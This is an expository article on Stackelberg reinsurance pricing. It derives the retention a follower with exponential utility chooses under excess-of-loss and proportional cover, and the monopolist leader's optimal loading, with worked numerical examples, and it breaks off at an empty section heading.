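# Stackelberg pricing by a leader with exponential utility facing followers with different loss models

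## The players, the order of play and exponential utility

Reinsurance is insurance for insurance companies. An insurer that has sold thousands of household or motor policies can pay a reinsurer to take over part of the claims, so that a severe storm does not use up its capital. A few very large reinsurers dominate the market. *Optimal Robust Reinsurance with Multiple Insurers* (Kroell, Jaimungal and Pesenti, 2024) reports that the fifty largest reinsurers had premiums of 353 billion US dollars in 2021, with 24 per cent going to the top two. A seller of that size sets its own price, and each client then decides how much cover to buy.

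Economists model reinsurance pricing as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. Here the leader is a reinsurer that sets prices and the followers are insurers that buy cover. The game has tractable solutions when every party has exponential utility, meaning that its aversion to risk does not change with its wealth. Pricing is harder when the insurers disagree about how often claims arrive and how large they are, because the reinsurer must then quote prices to buyers who assess the risk differently.

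### Who moves when, and who knows what

The game has one leader and any number of followers. At the start, the leader quotes each follower a price, and each follower then chooses how much of its claims to pass on to the leader. The contracts run unchanged until a fixed end date. As claims arrive, each follower pays the part it kept and the leader pays the rest. In *Endogenous Reinsurance Pricing in Large Competitive Insurance Markets*, Hu and Kong (2026) interpret a constant price of this kind as a stylised treaty whose terms the two sides settle at inception or renewal and revise only periodically.

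Hu and Kong state the usual assumption that all parameters of the model and the order of decisions are common knowledge. The leader therefore knows each follower's risk aversion and beliefs about its losses, and can work out how much cover that follower would buy at any price. This is a strong assumption, because a reinsurer can ask for a client's claims records more easily than it can observe the client's attitude to risk.

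A follower needs to know much less than the leader. In the model of Kroell and colleagues, a follower's wealth depends only on its own price, choice and claims, so it has no reason to guess what the other followers will do. The followers affect one another only through the leader, who carries all the ceded losses on one balance sheet. In Hu and Kong's model, insurers care about their wealth relative to the average insurer, so they also play a game among themselves after the leader moves.

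The parties can disagree about the losses. In Kroell and colleagues' model, each follower has its own probability model, trusts it fully and does not revise it after seeing the leader's price. The leader knows all of these models and must decide how to assess them.

### Equilibrium by backward induction

A Stackelberg equilibrium, which insurance mathematicians also call a Bowley solution, consists of a price and a response. The response is the best one available to the follower at that price, and no other price, paired with a best response to it, would leave the leader better off. *Stackelberg Equilibria in Monopoly Insurance Markets with Probability Weighting* (Andraos, Ghossoub and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. Under its wording, if a follower is indifferent between two amounts of cover, the equilibrium contains the amount the leader prefers.

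For example, suppose a follower can buy zero, one or two units of cover. It values the first unit at 10 and the second at 7, and each unit costs the leader 5 to provide. The leader can charge 6 or 9 per unit.

| Price per unit | Units bought | Follower's gain | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | −1 | 8 |

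Backward induction means solving the last mover's choice before the first mover's. At a price of 6 the follower does best with two units, and at 9 it does best with one. The leader, knowing this, compares a gain of 2 with a gain of 4 and charges 9. The leader cannot get the gain of 8 in the bottom row, because the follower would lose money on a second unit at that price.

After the follower has bought one unit at 9, both sides would gain from trading a second unit at 6. The game rules out this trade because it requires the leader to commit to a single posted price.

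The example also has a second Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player gains by changing only its own plan. Suppose the follower plans to buy two units at 6 and nothing at 9. The leader then earns 2 by charging 6 and nothing by charging 9, so it charges 6, and the follower can do no better than buy two units. But this equilibrium relies on the follower's threat to buy nothing at 9. If the leader did charge 9, the follower would gain by breaking the threat and buying one unit, which it values at 10.

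Subgame perfection removes equilibria of this kind by requiring the follower to respond optimally to every price the leader could name, including prices the leader never names in equilibrium. Andraos, Ghossoub and Zhu (2025), in *Subgame Perfect Nash Equilibria in Large Reinsurance Markets*, state the condition for a market with many insurers and many reinsurers. They find the equilibria by backward induction, starting with the insurers, who act last. With a single reinsurer, their concept reduces to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

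### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

A party with exponential utility attaches to wealth x the value

u(x) = −(1/a) exp(−a x),

where a > 0 is its risk aversion. The number a has units of one over money, so an a of 0.5 with money in millions is an a of 0.0005 with money in thousands. Followers have risk aversion γ (gamma) and the leader has risk aversion m.

Suppose the party starts with wealth w and takes on a gamble X. Then

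E[u(w + X)] = exp(−a w) · E[u(X)].

Starting wealth appears in expected utility only as a positive factor that is the same for every gamble, so it does not affect which gamble is best.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the party values as highly as the gamble itself. For a random loss L it is easiest to work with the sure cost that is as bad as facing L. Under exponential utility this cost is

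(1/a) ln E[exp(a L)].

Suppose a party with exponential utility and risk aversion a = 0.5 faces a loss L of either 0 or 2, each with probability one half. The average of exp(0.5 L) is (1 + e)/2, or about 1.859. Its natural logarithm is 0.620, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.24, the most the party would pay to be rid of the loss. The expected loss is 1, so the risk premium is 0.24. The party would pay the same 1.24 whether its wealth is 10 or 100, while a party with logarithmic utility would pay 1.056 at a wealth of 10 and 1.005 at a wealth of 100.

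Actuaries know the same formula as a premium rule. In *On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* (1974), Gerber asked what an insurer must charge for a risk to keep its expected utility unchanged. With exponential utility, the answer is the expression above. He proved that the premium always rises with a, and that for small a it is close to the expected loss plus a/2 times the variance. In the coin-toss example the variance is 1, so the approximation gives 1.25, while the exact premium is 1.24. As a falls to zero, the premium falls to the expected loss and the party becomes indifferent to risk.

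Gerber also gave an interpretation of a that does not depend on the insurer's preferences. An insurer that prices every risk by this rule keeps its probability of ever being ruined below exp(−a x), where x is its initial surplus. With a = 0.5 and x = 10, the bound is about 0.7 per cent.

His main theorem is that the exponential premium on the sum of two independent risks equals the sum of their premiums, and that no other utility function except the linear one has this property. Two independent coin-toss losses cost 2.48 together. If a single toss decides both losses, the theorem no longer applies. The party then faces a loss of 0 or 4, and the cost rises to 2.87. A leader who covers several followers against the same storm also faces dependent losses.

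Exponential utility has no wealth effects, which is convenient but not entirely realistic. An insurer that has just lost most of its capital would probably buy more reinsurance, but with exponential utility it would buy the same amount as before.

### Claims that arrive at random

In a loss model, claims arrive independently of one another at an average rate λ (lambda) per unit of time, and each claim has a random size Z drawn from a given distribution. The total of the claims is a compound Poisson process, which actuaries have used for about a century in the Cramér–Lundberg model.

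The cost of bearing such losses follows in two steps. Let S be the total of all claims over a period of length t. The number of claims has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and averaging over that number gives

E[exp(a S)] = exp(λ t (E[exp(a Z)] − 1)).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by a gives the certainty-equivalent cost over the whole period. Dividing by t as well gives the cost per unit of time:

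(λ/a) E[exp(a Z) − 1].

For exponentially distributed claims with mean ξ (xi), this simplifies to λξ / (1 − aξ), provided that aξ is below 1. If aξ is 1 or more, the cost is infinite and no premium would persuade the party to carry the risk, which Gerber calls uninsurable.

In a numerical example from Kroell and colleagues, two insurers each have a risk aversion of 0.5. Insurer 1 believes that claims arrive at rate 2 with mean size 1, while insurer 2 believes that they arrive at rate 2.5 with mean size 1.25. Expected losses per unit of time are 2 under insurer 1's model and 3.125 under insurer 2's, which is 56 per cent higher. The certainty-equivalent costs are 4 and 8.33, so the second is more than double the first. Because exponential utility weights large claims heavily, a modest disagreement about claim size leads to a large disagreement about the value of cover.

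Some papers, including Hu and Kong's, replace the claims process with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a given drift and variance, so only the mean and variance of the claims matter. This would lower the calculated cost from 4 to 3 for insurer 1 and from 8.33 to 5.08 for insurer 2. The approximation simplifies the algebra but leaves out much of the cost of rare large claims, which are a main reason for buying reinsurance.

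Kroell and colleagues divide claims into own losses, which hit one insurer, and shared losses, which hit all insurers at the same moment but not necessarily by the same amount. A single insurer can merge the two into one stream whose rate is the sum of their rates. The leader has to keep them separate because shared losses reach it from every insurer at once. Each insurer's model covers the whole market, so insurer 1 also models the losses of insurer 2.

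At a constant price, a follower with exponential utility has no reason to adjust its cover as claims come in during the contract. Kroell and colleagues solve the follower's problem in continuous time and find that, at such a price, the best choice depends neither on current wealth nor on the date. We can therefore find that choice by comparing costs per unit of time.

### Retention, types of cover and the safety loading

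A contract specifies how the follower and the leader split each claim. The follower pays a part set by its retention α, and the leader pays the rest, so a higher α means less reinsurance. Under proportional cover, α is a share. With α = 0.4, the follower pays 1.2 of a claim of 3 and the leader pays 1.8. Under excess-of-loss cover, α is a limit. With α = 1, the follower pays the first 1 of the same claim and the leader pays 2. The follower would pay all of a claim of 0.8 under this excess-of-loss contract, but the leader would pay 0.48 of it under the proportional one. Some excess-of-loss contracts also cap the leader's payment per claim, and the follower then also pays anything above the cap.

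The leader's price takes the form of a safety loading c, a markup over expected covered losses. Writing r(Z, α) for the part of a claim that the follower keeps, the premium per unit of time is

(1 + c) λ E[Z − r(Z, α)].

Kroell and colleagues follow the convention of computing this expectation under the follower's own loss model, so the same loading can produce quite different premiums. With a loading of 0.5 and a retention limit of 1, insurer 1 in the example above pays 1.10 per unit of time and insurer 2 pays 2.11, because insurer 2 expects more claims to exceed the limit.

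These pieces give each side's objective. A follower wants to minimise the premium plus the certainty-equivalent cost of what it keeps:

(1 + c) λ E[Z − r(Z, α)] + (λ/γ) E[exp(γ r(Z, α)) − 1].

Without reinsurance, insurer 1 bears a cost of 4. With the contract just described, it pays a premium of 1.10 and bears a cost of 1.57 on the claims it keeps, for a total of 2.68. The leader maximizes its premiums minus the certainty-equivalent cost of the claims it covers. If it has a risk aversion of 0.1 and shares insurer 1's loss model, those claims cost it 0.82, which leaves a gain of 0.29. Both sides are better off, although insurer 1 would do slightly better with a lower limit, and the leader has not yet optimized its loading.

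### Where the model comes from

The Bowley solution is named after the British economist Arthur Bowley, who analysed bilateral monopoly, a market with one seller and one buyer, in 1928. Ståhl (1979), in *Wicksell, Bowley, Schumpeter and the Dolls' Eyes*, argues that it should have been named after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, described a leading firm that commits to an output before its rivals choose theirs. Hans Bühlmann in 1968 and Hans Gerber in 1984 applied the idea to reinsurance, but only for proportional cover. In 1985 Chan and Gerber, in *The Reinsurer's Monopoly and the Bowley Solution*, dropped that restriction and solved the game for one insurer with exponential utility, facing a reinsurer that is either risk-neutral or also has exponential utility. Later papers often credit Chan and Gerber with the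 first application to insurance, but they cite the two earlier ones in their introduction. In 2018 Lv Chen and Yang Shen moved the game into continuous time, with exponential utility on both sides and Brownian losses, and Duni Hu and coauthors treated compound Poisson claims with a reinsurer unsure of the claim rate. Most of this work considered only one insurer. Kroell and colleagues introduced several insurers with different loss models into the continuous-time game, mainly for a leader that maximises expected wealth, with an exponential-utility leader as a comparison. Hu and Kong give the leader exponential utility throughout, let the number of insurers grow without limit, and find that the equilibrium price need not be unique.

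## How a follower responds to a price

Backward induction starts with the follower, because the leader cannot compare prices until it knows how much cover followers would buy at each price. A follower facing a fixed loading c treats its own and shared losses as a single stream of claims with rate λ and sizes Z. It chooses its retention to maximise the expected utility of its wealth at the end date T.

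### Why the best retention is constant

The follower could in principle change its retention at any moment, for example by buying more cover after a bad year. Kroell and colleagues allow for this and solve the problem by dynamic programming. They use a value function J(t, x), the highest expected utility the follower can still reach at time t if its wealth is x. At the end date T the follower has nothing left to decide, so J(T, x) = u(x) = −(1/γ) exp(−γx).

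Before the end date, the follower's wealth grows by the premium income p from its own customers, less the premium it pays the leader. Now and then a claim arrives and wealth drops by r(Z, a), the part of the claim that the follower keeps when its retention is a. J is already the best value within reach, so no choice of a can make it rise on average, and the best choice keeps it level. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation expresses this condition:

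0 = ∂J/∂t + max over a of { (p − (1 + c) λ E[Z − r(Z, a)]) ∂J/∂x + λ E[J(t, x − r(Z, a)) − J(t, x)] }.

Exponential utility suggests trying a value function of the same shape,

J(t, x) = −(1/γ) exp(−γ[x + f(t)]), with f(T) = 0.

Its time derivative is −γ f′(t) J, its wealth derivative is −γJ, and a claim multiplies it by exp(γ r(Z, a)). Every term in the equation therefore contains J as a factor. Dividing by −γJ, which is positive, leaves

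0 = f′(t) + max over a of { p − (1 + c) λ E[Z − r(Z, a)] − (λ/γ) E[exp(γ r(Z, a)) − 1] }.

The expression in braces depends on neither wealth nor time, so the same retention is best at every moment. As before, the two terms subtracted from p make up the follower's total cost, which the follower only has to minimise once. If the maximum of the expression is K, then f(t) = K(T − t), and the follower values its position at its current wealth plus K for each remaining unit of time.

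A solution to this equation still needs a proof that no other plan does better. The equation implies that, under any plan for changing the retention, J evaluated at current wealth falls or stays level on average, so expected final utility cannot exceed J at the start. The constant retention keeps J level on average and so reaches that bound. Brachetta and Ceci (2019), in *Optimal excess-of-loss reinsurance for stochastic factor risk models*, prove a theorem of this kind for a more general follower, whose claim rate and claim sizes change with an outside factor such as the weather or traffic.

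### The condition for the best retention

Write r′(Z, a) for the derivative of the kept part with respect to a. Setting the derivative of the braces to zero gives the first-order condition in Proposition 3.2 of Kroell and colleagues:

E[ r′(Z, α) · (1 + c − exp(γ r(Z, α))) ] = 0.

If the follower raises its retention slightly, it pays r′ more of a claim of size Z. It saves 1 + c in premium for each unit of expected loss it takes back. Paying that unit on top of the r it already pays reduces its utility u′(x − r)/u′(x) = exp(γr) times as much as paying it when there is no claim. At the best retention, the premium saving and the utility loss from the extra payments balance on average over claims.

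The claim rate λ multiplies both the premium saved by retaining more risk and the disutility of the retained losses, so it cancels. A follower that expects twice as many claims therefore chooses the same retention, whatever the type of contract. This depends on the convention that the leader computes the premium under the follower's own loss model. If insurer 1 from the earlier example instead paid an excess-of-loss premium computed under insurer 2's model, which has more frequent and larger claims, it would consider the cover badly overpriced. At γ = 0.5 and a loading of 100 per cent, it would raise its retention limit from 1.39 to 3.05.

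The first-order condition also holds at a minimum, so a second condition is necessary. The second derivative of the braces, divided by λ, is

E[ r″(Z, α) · (1 + c − exp(γ r(Z, α))) ] − γ E[ r′(Z, α)² exp(γ r(Z, α)) ],

where r″ is the second derivative of the kept part. The subtracted term is always positive. It is therefore enough to require that the first expectation be zero or negative, which is the second condition in Proposition 3.2. Kroell and colleagues concede that this may look like a strong requirement, but they know of no example in the literature that violates it. It guarantees only a local maximum, so each type of cover needs its own check that no distant retention does better.

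### Excess-of-loss cover

Under excess-of-loss cover the follower keeps the smaller of Z and α. Raising the limit a little changes its payment only on claims larger than α, and on each of those it pays exactly α. The first-order condition becomes

P(Z > α) · (1 + c − exp(γα)) = 0,

and therefore

α = ln(1 + c)/γ.

With γ = 0.5 and a loading of 100 per cent, the limit is ln 2/0.5 = 1.386. The bracket is positive at every lower limit and negative at every higher one, so this is the best limit overall. If every possible claim is below 1.386, the follower buys no cover.

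The follower keeps each claim up to the size at which one more unit of loss hurts 1 + c times as much as it would without a claim. Beyond that size, it is cheaper to pay the leader to cover the excess. When the loading c is zero, the limit is zero and the follower buys full cover. In the earlier example, with a loading of 50 per cent, insurer 1 had a limit of 1 and a total cost of 2.68 per unit of time. The formula gives a limit of 0.811, which lowers the cost only to 2.67, so the follower loses little in this example by choosing a slightly different limit.

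Chan and Gerber found the same logarithm in their one-period model, where the price of cover can vary by outcome. With exponential utility, the loss their insurer keeps in each outcome is the logarithm of the price there divided by the insurer's risk aversion, up to a constant that shifts the payment and the premium equally. Arrow's *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles* (1973) gives a related condition. At the best policy, expected marginal utility divided by the highest marginal utility equals the ratio of benefits to premium, which is 1/(1 + c) here. Over a very short interval there is almost certainly no claim, so expected marginal utility is the marginal utility without one, and Arrow's condition reduces to exp(γα) = 1 + c.

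The follower's loss model does not appear in the formula, so insurers 1 and 2 choose the same limit of 1.386 if they have the same risk aversion and face the same loading, even though they disagree about both the frequency and the size of claims. Brachetta and Ceci derive the same formula and call its independence from claim sizes "quite unrealistic", since buyers of this cover worry most about extreme claims. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the follower passes on everything above 1.386, however large the claim, so the size of extreme claims does not affect where its cover should begin. It does affect the premium, which is 1.00 per unit of time for insurer 1 and 2.06 for insurer 2.

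Under a safety loading, the follower's limit does not depend on the claim distribution. Both the price of the cover just above the limit and its value to the follower are proportional to the chance that a claim exceeds the limit, so that chance cancels. Brachetta and Ceci also consider a premium equal to the expected covered loss plus θ times the expected square of the leader's payment on each claim, where θ is the loading. For exponentially distributed claims with mean ξ, the limit is then ln(1 + 2θξ)/γ. With θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, insurer 1 chooses 1.386 and insurer 2 chooses 1.622. Insurer 2 expects larger claims, which are expensive to cover under this premium, so it keeps more of each claim.

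Interest makes the limit vary with time. If wealth earns interest at a rate i, a unit paid at time t reduces final wealth by exp(i(T − t)), and the limit becomes exp(−i(T − t)) ln(1 + c)/γ, which still does not depend on wealth. At 5 per cent interest, the limit in a one-year contract would rise from 1.319 at the start to 1.386 at the end.

### Proportional cover

Under proportional cover the follower pays αZ of each claim, and the first-order condition is

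(1 + c) E[Z] = E[Z exp(γαZ)].

The expression in braces in the follower's equation is strictly concave in the share kept, so a solution between 0 and 1 is the best choice overall. This solution usually has no explicit formula because the expectation on the right depends on the claim-size distribution.

An exception is the Gamma distribution, which Kroell and colleagues use in their examples. It has a shape parameter s and a scale parameter ξ, and its mean is sξ. With s = 1 it is the exponential distribution. For Gamma claims E[Z exp(γαZ)] equals sξ (1 − αγξ)^−(s+1), provided that αγξ is below 1, so

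1 + c = (1 − αγξ)^−(s+1),

or, solved for the share,

α = [1 − (1 + c)^(−1/(s+1))]/(γξ).

With γ = 0.5, ξ = 1, s = 1 and a loading of 100 per cent, the follower keeps 59 per cent of each claim. If ξ rises to 1.25, as in insurer 2's model, it keeps 47 per cent. If the shape s rises to 2 while ξ stays at 1, the average claim doubles and the follower keeps 41 per cent. A follower that expects larger claims shares more of them, because a fixed share of a very large claim is a large loss.

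A follower stops buying proportional cover when the loading is high enough. Insurer 1 stops at a loading of 300 per cent and insurer 2 at 611 per cent. If claims have no maximum size, however, a follower always buys some excess-of-loss cover. At a loading of 300 per cent, insurer 1 still buys cover for claims above 2.77, which are one in sixteen.

Some claim-size distributions have tails so heavy that E[exp(kZ)] is infinite for every positive k. Under exponential utility, a follower that keeps any fixed positive share of such claims has an expected utility of minus infinity, so it would pass on every claim in full at any finite price. Excess-of-loss cover avoids this because the follower never pays more than its limit on a single claim.

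### A higher price reduces demand

In every example so far the follower keeps more of its losses as the loading rises. Corollary 3.3 of Kroell and colleagues proves this for a general contract. The first-order condition has to hold at each loading, so its left side stays at zero as c changes. Differentiating it with respect to c gives

dα/dc = E[r′] / { γ E[(r′)² exp(γr)] − E[r″ · (1 + c − exp(γr))] }.

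The numerator is positive because a higher retention makes the follower pay more. The denominator is also positive because it is the negative of the second derivative in the earlier condition. Under excess-of-loss cover the formula simplifies to 1/(γ(1 + c)). At γ = 0.5 and a loading of 100 per cent, ten extra percentage points of loading raise the limit by about 0.1.

A second proof uses no derivatives and works for any menu of contracts. Suppose the follower picks contract A at a price factor of 1.5 and contract B at a price factor of 2. Let D be the expected covered loss under a contract and C the cost of the losses the follower keeps. Because the follower chose optimally both times,

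1.5 D(A) + C(A) ≤ 1.5 D(B) + C(B) and 2 D(B) + C(B) ≤ 2 D(A) + C(A).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the C terms leaves 0.5 D(B) ≤ 0.5 D(A), so the follower never buys more expected cover at the higher price. Hu and Kong find that retention still rises with the premium when followers also compare their wealth with one another's.

How fast demand falls depends on the loss model, even under excess-of-loss cover. For exponentially distributed claims the expected covered loss per unit of time is λξ exp(−α/ξ). Putting in the follower's limit gives a demand curve with constant elasticity:

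λξ (1 + c)^(−1/(γξ)).

Insurer 1's demand is 2/(1 + c)² and insurer 2's is 3.125/(1 + c)^1.6. A 1 per cent rise in 1 + c therefore reduces insurer 1's expected cover by about 2 per cent and insurer 2's by about 1.6 per cent. Both insurers adjust their limits in the same way, but insurer 2's cover falls less because more of its expected losses lie far above the limit, where a small change in the limit makes no difference.

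### Why excess-of-loss cover is the best form

So far the type of contract has been fixed, and the follower has chosen only one number. Suppose instead that it can choose any rule ℓ(z) for the part of a claim of size z that it keeps, as long as ℓ(z) lies between 0 and z. It then wants to maximise

E[ (1 + c) ℓ(Z) − (1/γ) exp(γ ℓ(Z)) ].

How much the follower keeps of one claim does not affect any other claim, so the follower can choose the amount ℓ separately for each claim size z. The expression inside the expectation rises with ℓ until ℓ = ln(1 + c)/γ and falls after that. The follower therefore keeps the whole claim if it is smaller than ln(1 + c)/γ and keeps that amount if it is larger. This is excess-of-loss cover with the limit already derived.

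*Optimality of Excess-Loss Reinsurance under a Mean-Variance Criterion* (Li, Li and Young, 2017) uses this claim-by-claim argument for an insurer that weighs the mean of its final wealth against the variance. Without interest, that insurer's best limit is c/γ. The paper then gives the limit for exponential utility, ln(1 + c)/γ, as a straightforward extension. The two limits are close at low loadings. With γ = 0.5, they are 0.200 and 0.191 at a loading of 10 per cent, but 2 and 1.386 at 100 per cent, because exponential utility penalises large losses more than the variance does.

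The table compares the two forms of cover at a loading of 100 per cent and γ = 0.5, with exponentially distributed claims. Premiums and total costs are per unit of time.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost without cover | 4.00 | 8.33 |
| Excess-of-loss: limit | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Excess-of-loss: premium | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| Excess-of-loss: total cost | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| Proportional: share kept | 59% | 47% |
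| Proportional: premium | 1.66 | 3.32 |
| Proportional: total cost | 3.31 | 5.39 |

Both insurers pay a lower premium for excess-of-loss cover than for proportional cover and still end up better off. Much of the premium for proportional cover goes toward small claims, which they could bear themselves at little risk.

The result belongs to an older line of work on deductibles. Karl Borch's *Optimal Insurance Arrangements* (1975) restates Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, if the premium is a fixed multiple of the expected payment, the best policy for a risk-averse buyer pays nothing below a deductible and the whole excess above it. The theorem concerns a single loss, which could be a year's total claims, so it implies that the follower would do even better with a contract that covered its total claims above a threshold for a premium fixed at the start. Excess-of-loss cover is best only among contracts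 that divide each claim as it arrives.

It is also best only for the follower, and only when the premium is proportional to expected cover. A leader may prefer to sell proportional contracts, which is why Kroell and colleagues keep the contract type general. They report that Chen and Shen (2019) found proportional cover to be best for parties that weigh mean against variance when the premium is based on the variance of the covered losses. In *Optimal Insurance to Maximize Exponential Utility*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) derive a condition that only implicitly determines the best contract for an exponential-utility buyer under any convex premium rule, and they compute the contract numerically.

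### Cover with a policy limit

Leaders often cap what they pay on each claim, for instance because their own reinsurance is capped. Suppose the leader sets a cap L and the follower chooses α, so that the leader covers the part of a claim between α and α + L.

If the follower raises α slightly, the covered layer moves up. On a claim that ends inside the layer, the follower pays slightly more. On a claim that goes past the top, it pays Z − L both before and after the change, because the leader still pays L in full. Only claims between α and α + L matter for the choice, and on those the follower pays exactly α. The first-order condition is

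P(α < Z < α + L) · (1 + c − exp(γα)) = 0,

so the retention is again ln(1 + c)/γ, as Kroell and colleagues find.

The cap still makes the follower worse off. With L = 1 and a loading of 100 per cent, insurer 1 keeps its limit of 1.386 and pays a premium of 0.63 instead of 1.00, but its total cost rises from 3.00 to 3.37. This is slightly more than the 3.31 it would have under proportional cover at the same loading.

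## How the leader prices against one follower

Suppose the leader faces a single follower and accepts that follower's loss model. It knows that if it charges a loading of c, the follower will choose a retention limit of α = ln(1 + c)/γ. The leader can therefore choose α itself by setting 1 + c = exp(γα). It picks the α that maximizes its premiums minus its certainty-equivalent cost.

Chen and Shen (2018), in *On a New Paradigm of Optimal Reinsurance*, find that with constant parameters the leader's best price never depends on past losses, even though their model allows the leader to raise its price after a bad year. In the model, losses follow a Brownian motion and both sides have exponential utility. As with the follower's constant retention, the reason is that wealth does not affect how an exponential-utility leader ranks its options. The leader can therefore choose one price by comparing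 profits per unit of time.

### Deriving the price

Claims arrive at rate λ, and their sizes are exponentially distributed with mean ξ. A share exp(−α/ξ) of them exceeds the limit α. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the excess over α is also exponentially distributed with mean ξ. The leader's expected payments per unit of time are therefore λξ exp(−α/ξ), and its premium is exp(γα) times that amount.

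The leader's position is the same as that of an insurer whose claims arrive at the lower rate λ exp(−α/ξ) with mean size ξ. The cost formula for exponentially distributed claims, applied with the leader's risk aversion m, gives

λ exp(−α/ξ) · ξ/(1 − mξ).

Subtracting this from the premium gives the leader's profit rate:

λξ exp(−α/ξ) · [exp(γα) − 1/(1 − mξ)].

A higher limit raises the price in the bracket but shrinks the amount of cover sold. The derivative of the profit rate with respect to α is

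λ exp(−α/ξ) · [1/(1 − mξ) − (1 − γξ) exp(γα)].

If γξ and mξ are both below 1, this is positive for small α and negative for large α, so the profit rate has a single peak. Setting the bracket to zero and replacing exp(γα) with 1 + η*, where η* is the equilibrium loading, gives

1 + η* = 1/[(1 − γξ)(1 − mξ)].

If γ = 0.5, ξ = 1 and m = 0.1, then 1 + η* = 1/(0.5 × 0.9) = 2.22, a loading of 122 per cent, and the follower's limit is ln(2.22)/0.5 = 1.60. The table shows what the leader would earn at this and other prices if claims arrive at rate 2, as they do for insurer 1.

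| Price factor 1 + c | Follower's limit | Premium | Leader's cost | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.33 | 0.99 | 0.346 |
| 2.00 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.444 |
| 2.22 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| 3.00 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.420 |
| 4.00 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.361 |

Profit changes little near the peak, so the leader does not need a precise estimate of the follower's risk aversion. If it estimated γ as 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would charge 1.85 or 2.78 respectively, and its profit in either case would be 0.432, 4 per cent below the maximum.

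### A markup and a charge for risk

The price is the product of two factors. One, 1/(1 − mξ), is the leader's cost of covering one unit of expected loss, which is 1 for a risk-neutral leader and 1.11 in the example.

The other factor, 1/(1 − γξ), is a monopolist's markup. A monopolist facing demand with constant elasticity e charges e/(e − 1) times its unit cost. The follower's demand has constant elasticity 1/(γξ), so that ratio is 1/(1 − γξ). For insurer 1 the elasticity is 2, so the leader charges twice its unit cost.

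A more risk-averse follower pays more because it is less willing to give up cover when the price rises. Larger claims have the same effect. For insurer 2, whose claims have mean 1.25, the elasticity is only 1.6 and the markup is 2.67. A leader with m = 0.1 and the same loss model as insurer 2 would charge 3.05 times the expected loss. Neither factor depends on the claim rate λ, so a follower with twice as many claims pays the same loading and earns the leader twice the profit.

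The product form depends on the exponential distribution, under which the leader's unit cost is the same at every limit. For other claim sizes the same calculation gives

The leader's optimal loading η* satisfies 1 + η* = E[exp(m(Z − α)) | Z > α] / (1 − γ E[Z − α | Z > α]), where α = ln(1 + η*)/γ.

The numerator is again a charge for the leader's risk and the denominator produces a markup, but both now depend on the limit. The leader has to solve the equation numerically. The result also follows from the utility-maximising equilibrium of Kroell and colleagues when there is one insurer and no uncertainty about the loss model.

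Gu, Viens and Shen (2019), in *Optimal excess-of-loss reinsurance contract with ambiguity aversion in the principal-agent model*, derive the closed form in a model where both parties also earn interest, invest in a stock, and may distrust their estimates of the claim rate. The stock does not affect the reinsurance price. A leader that distrusts its estimate multiplies the price by a further factor above 1. Hu, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Robust reinsurance contracts with uncertainty about jump risk*, had already studied such a leader for both proportional and excess-of-loss cover.

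Interest makes the price fall over the life of the contract. At an interest rate i, Gu and colleagues' formula multiplies both γ and m by exp(i(T − t)). In the example, with a one-year contract and 5 per cent interest, the price factor falls from 2.36 at the start to 2.22 at the end. The follower's limit also falls slightly, from 1.63 to 1.60, because the leader lowers the price. At a fixed loading, the limit would have risen.

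Gu and colleagues also require the leader's loading to be at least the loading the follower charges its own customers. Otherwise the follower could pass on all its claims and keep a sure profit. The formula price falls towards the end of the contract, and if it reaches this floor, the leader then charges the floor.

The leader prefers to sell proportional cover at its best price. With the same parameters, the leader's best loading for proportional cover is about 121 per cent, almost the same as before, and the follower keeps 65 per cent of each claim. The leader's profit rises from 0.45 to 0.81, the follower's spending on premiums rises from 0.90 to 1.53, and the follower's total cost rises from 3.10 to 3.47.

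### When claims are too large for the formula

The closed form requires both γξ and mξ to be below 1, each for a different reason. Gu and colleagues assume both conditions, noting that their framework otherwise runs into mathematical difficulties.

The leader's unit cost grows without bound as mξ approaches 1. With γ = 0.5, ξ = 1 and m = 0.9, the price factor is 20 and the follower insures only claims above 5.99, which make up one in 400 claims. Once mξ reaches 1, the unit cost is infinite and the leader will not sell uncapped cover at any price, however high the follower's limit.

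When γξ is 1 or more, there are still gains from trade, but the game has no equilibrium because the leader always gains by raising its price. The elasticity of demand is then at most 1, so a higher price leaves the premium unchanged or raises it, while the leader covers fewer losses. Suppose γ = 1.2 and ξ = 1, with claims arriving at rate 2. At a price factor of 10, the follower pays 2.94 per unit of time for cover with an expected payout of 0.29. At a price factor of 1,000, it pays 6.32 for an expected payout of 0.006. The follower will pay almost anything to insure the largest claims because its own cost would be infinite without cover.

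Both problems disappear if claims cannot exceed some maximum size M. All the expectations are then finite, and the leader cannot raise its price forever, because at a price factor of exp(γM) the follower's limit reaches M and the follower stops buying. The profit rate is continuous in the follower's limit from 0 to M, so it has a maximum. For example, suppose claims are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so that the mean is still 1. With γ = 1.2 and m = 0.1, the leader's best price factor is 3.01 and the follower's limit is 0.92. With γ = 0.5, the best price factor is 1.51, compared with 2.22 for exponentially distributed claims with the same mean. Much of the leader's pricing power in the closed form therefore comes from the possibility of very large claims.

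If the leader pays at most 1 on each claim, its cost is finite at any m. With m = 1, ξ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the best price factor is 3.16, whereas uncapped cover has no price. But the follower still bears the part of each claim above the cap, so if γξ is 1 or more, its expected utility is minus infinity whatever cover it buys.

Bounded losses matter more when the leader is averse both to risk and to error in its loss model. Kroell and colleagues show that such a leader reweights the frequency of each claim by an exponential of an exponential of the covered loss. Uncapped cover then has infinite cost even when claims are exponentially distributed with a small mean. They conclude that a solution exists only in very restrictive cases, such as when covered losses are bounded. They prefer to model the leader as maximising expected wealth, because this does not penalise large losses twice.

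### A price for every state of the world

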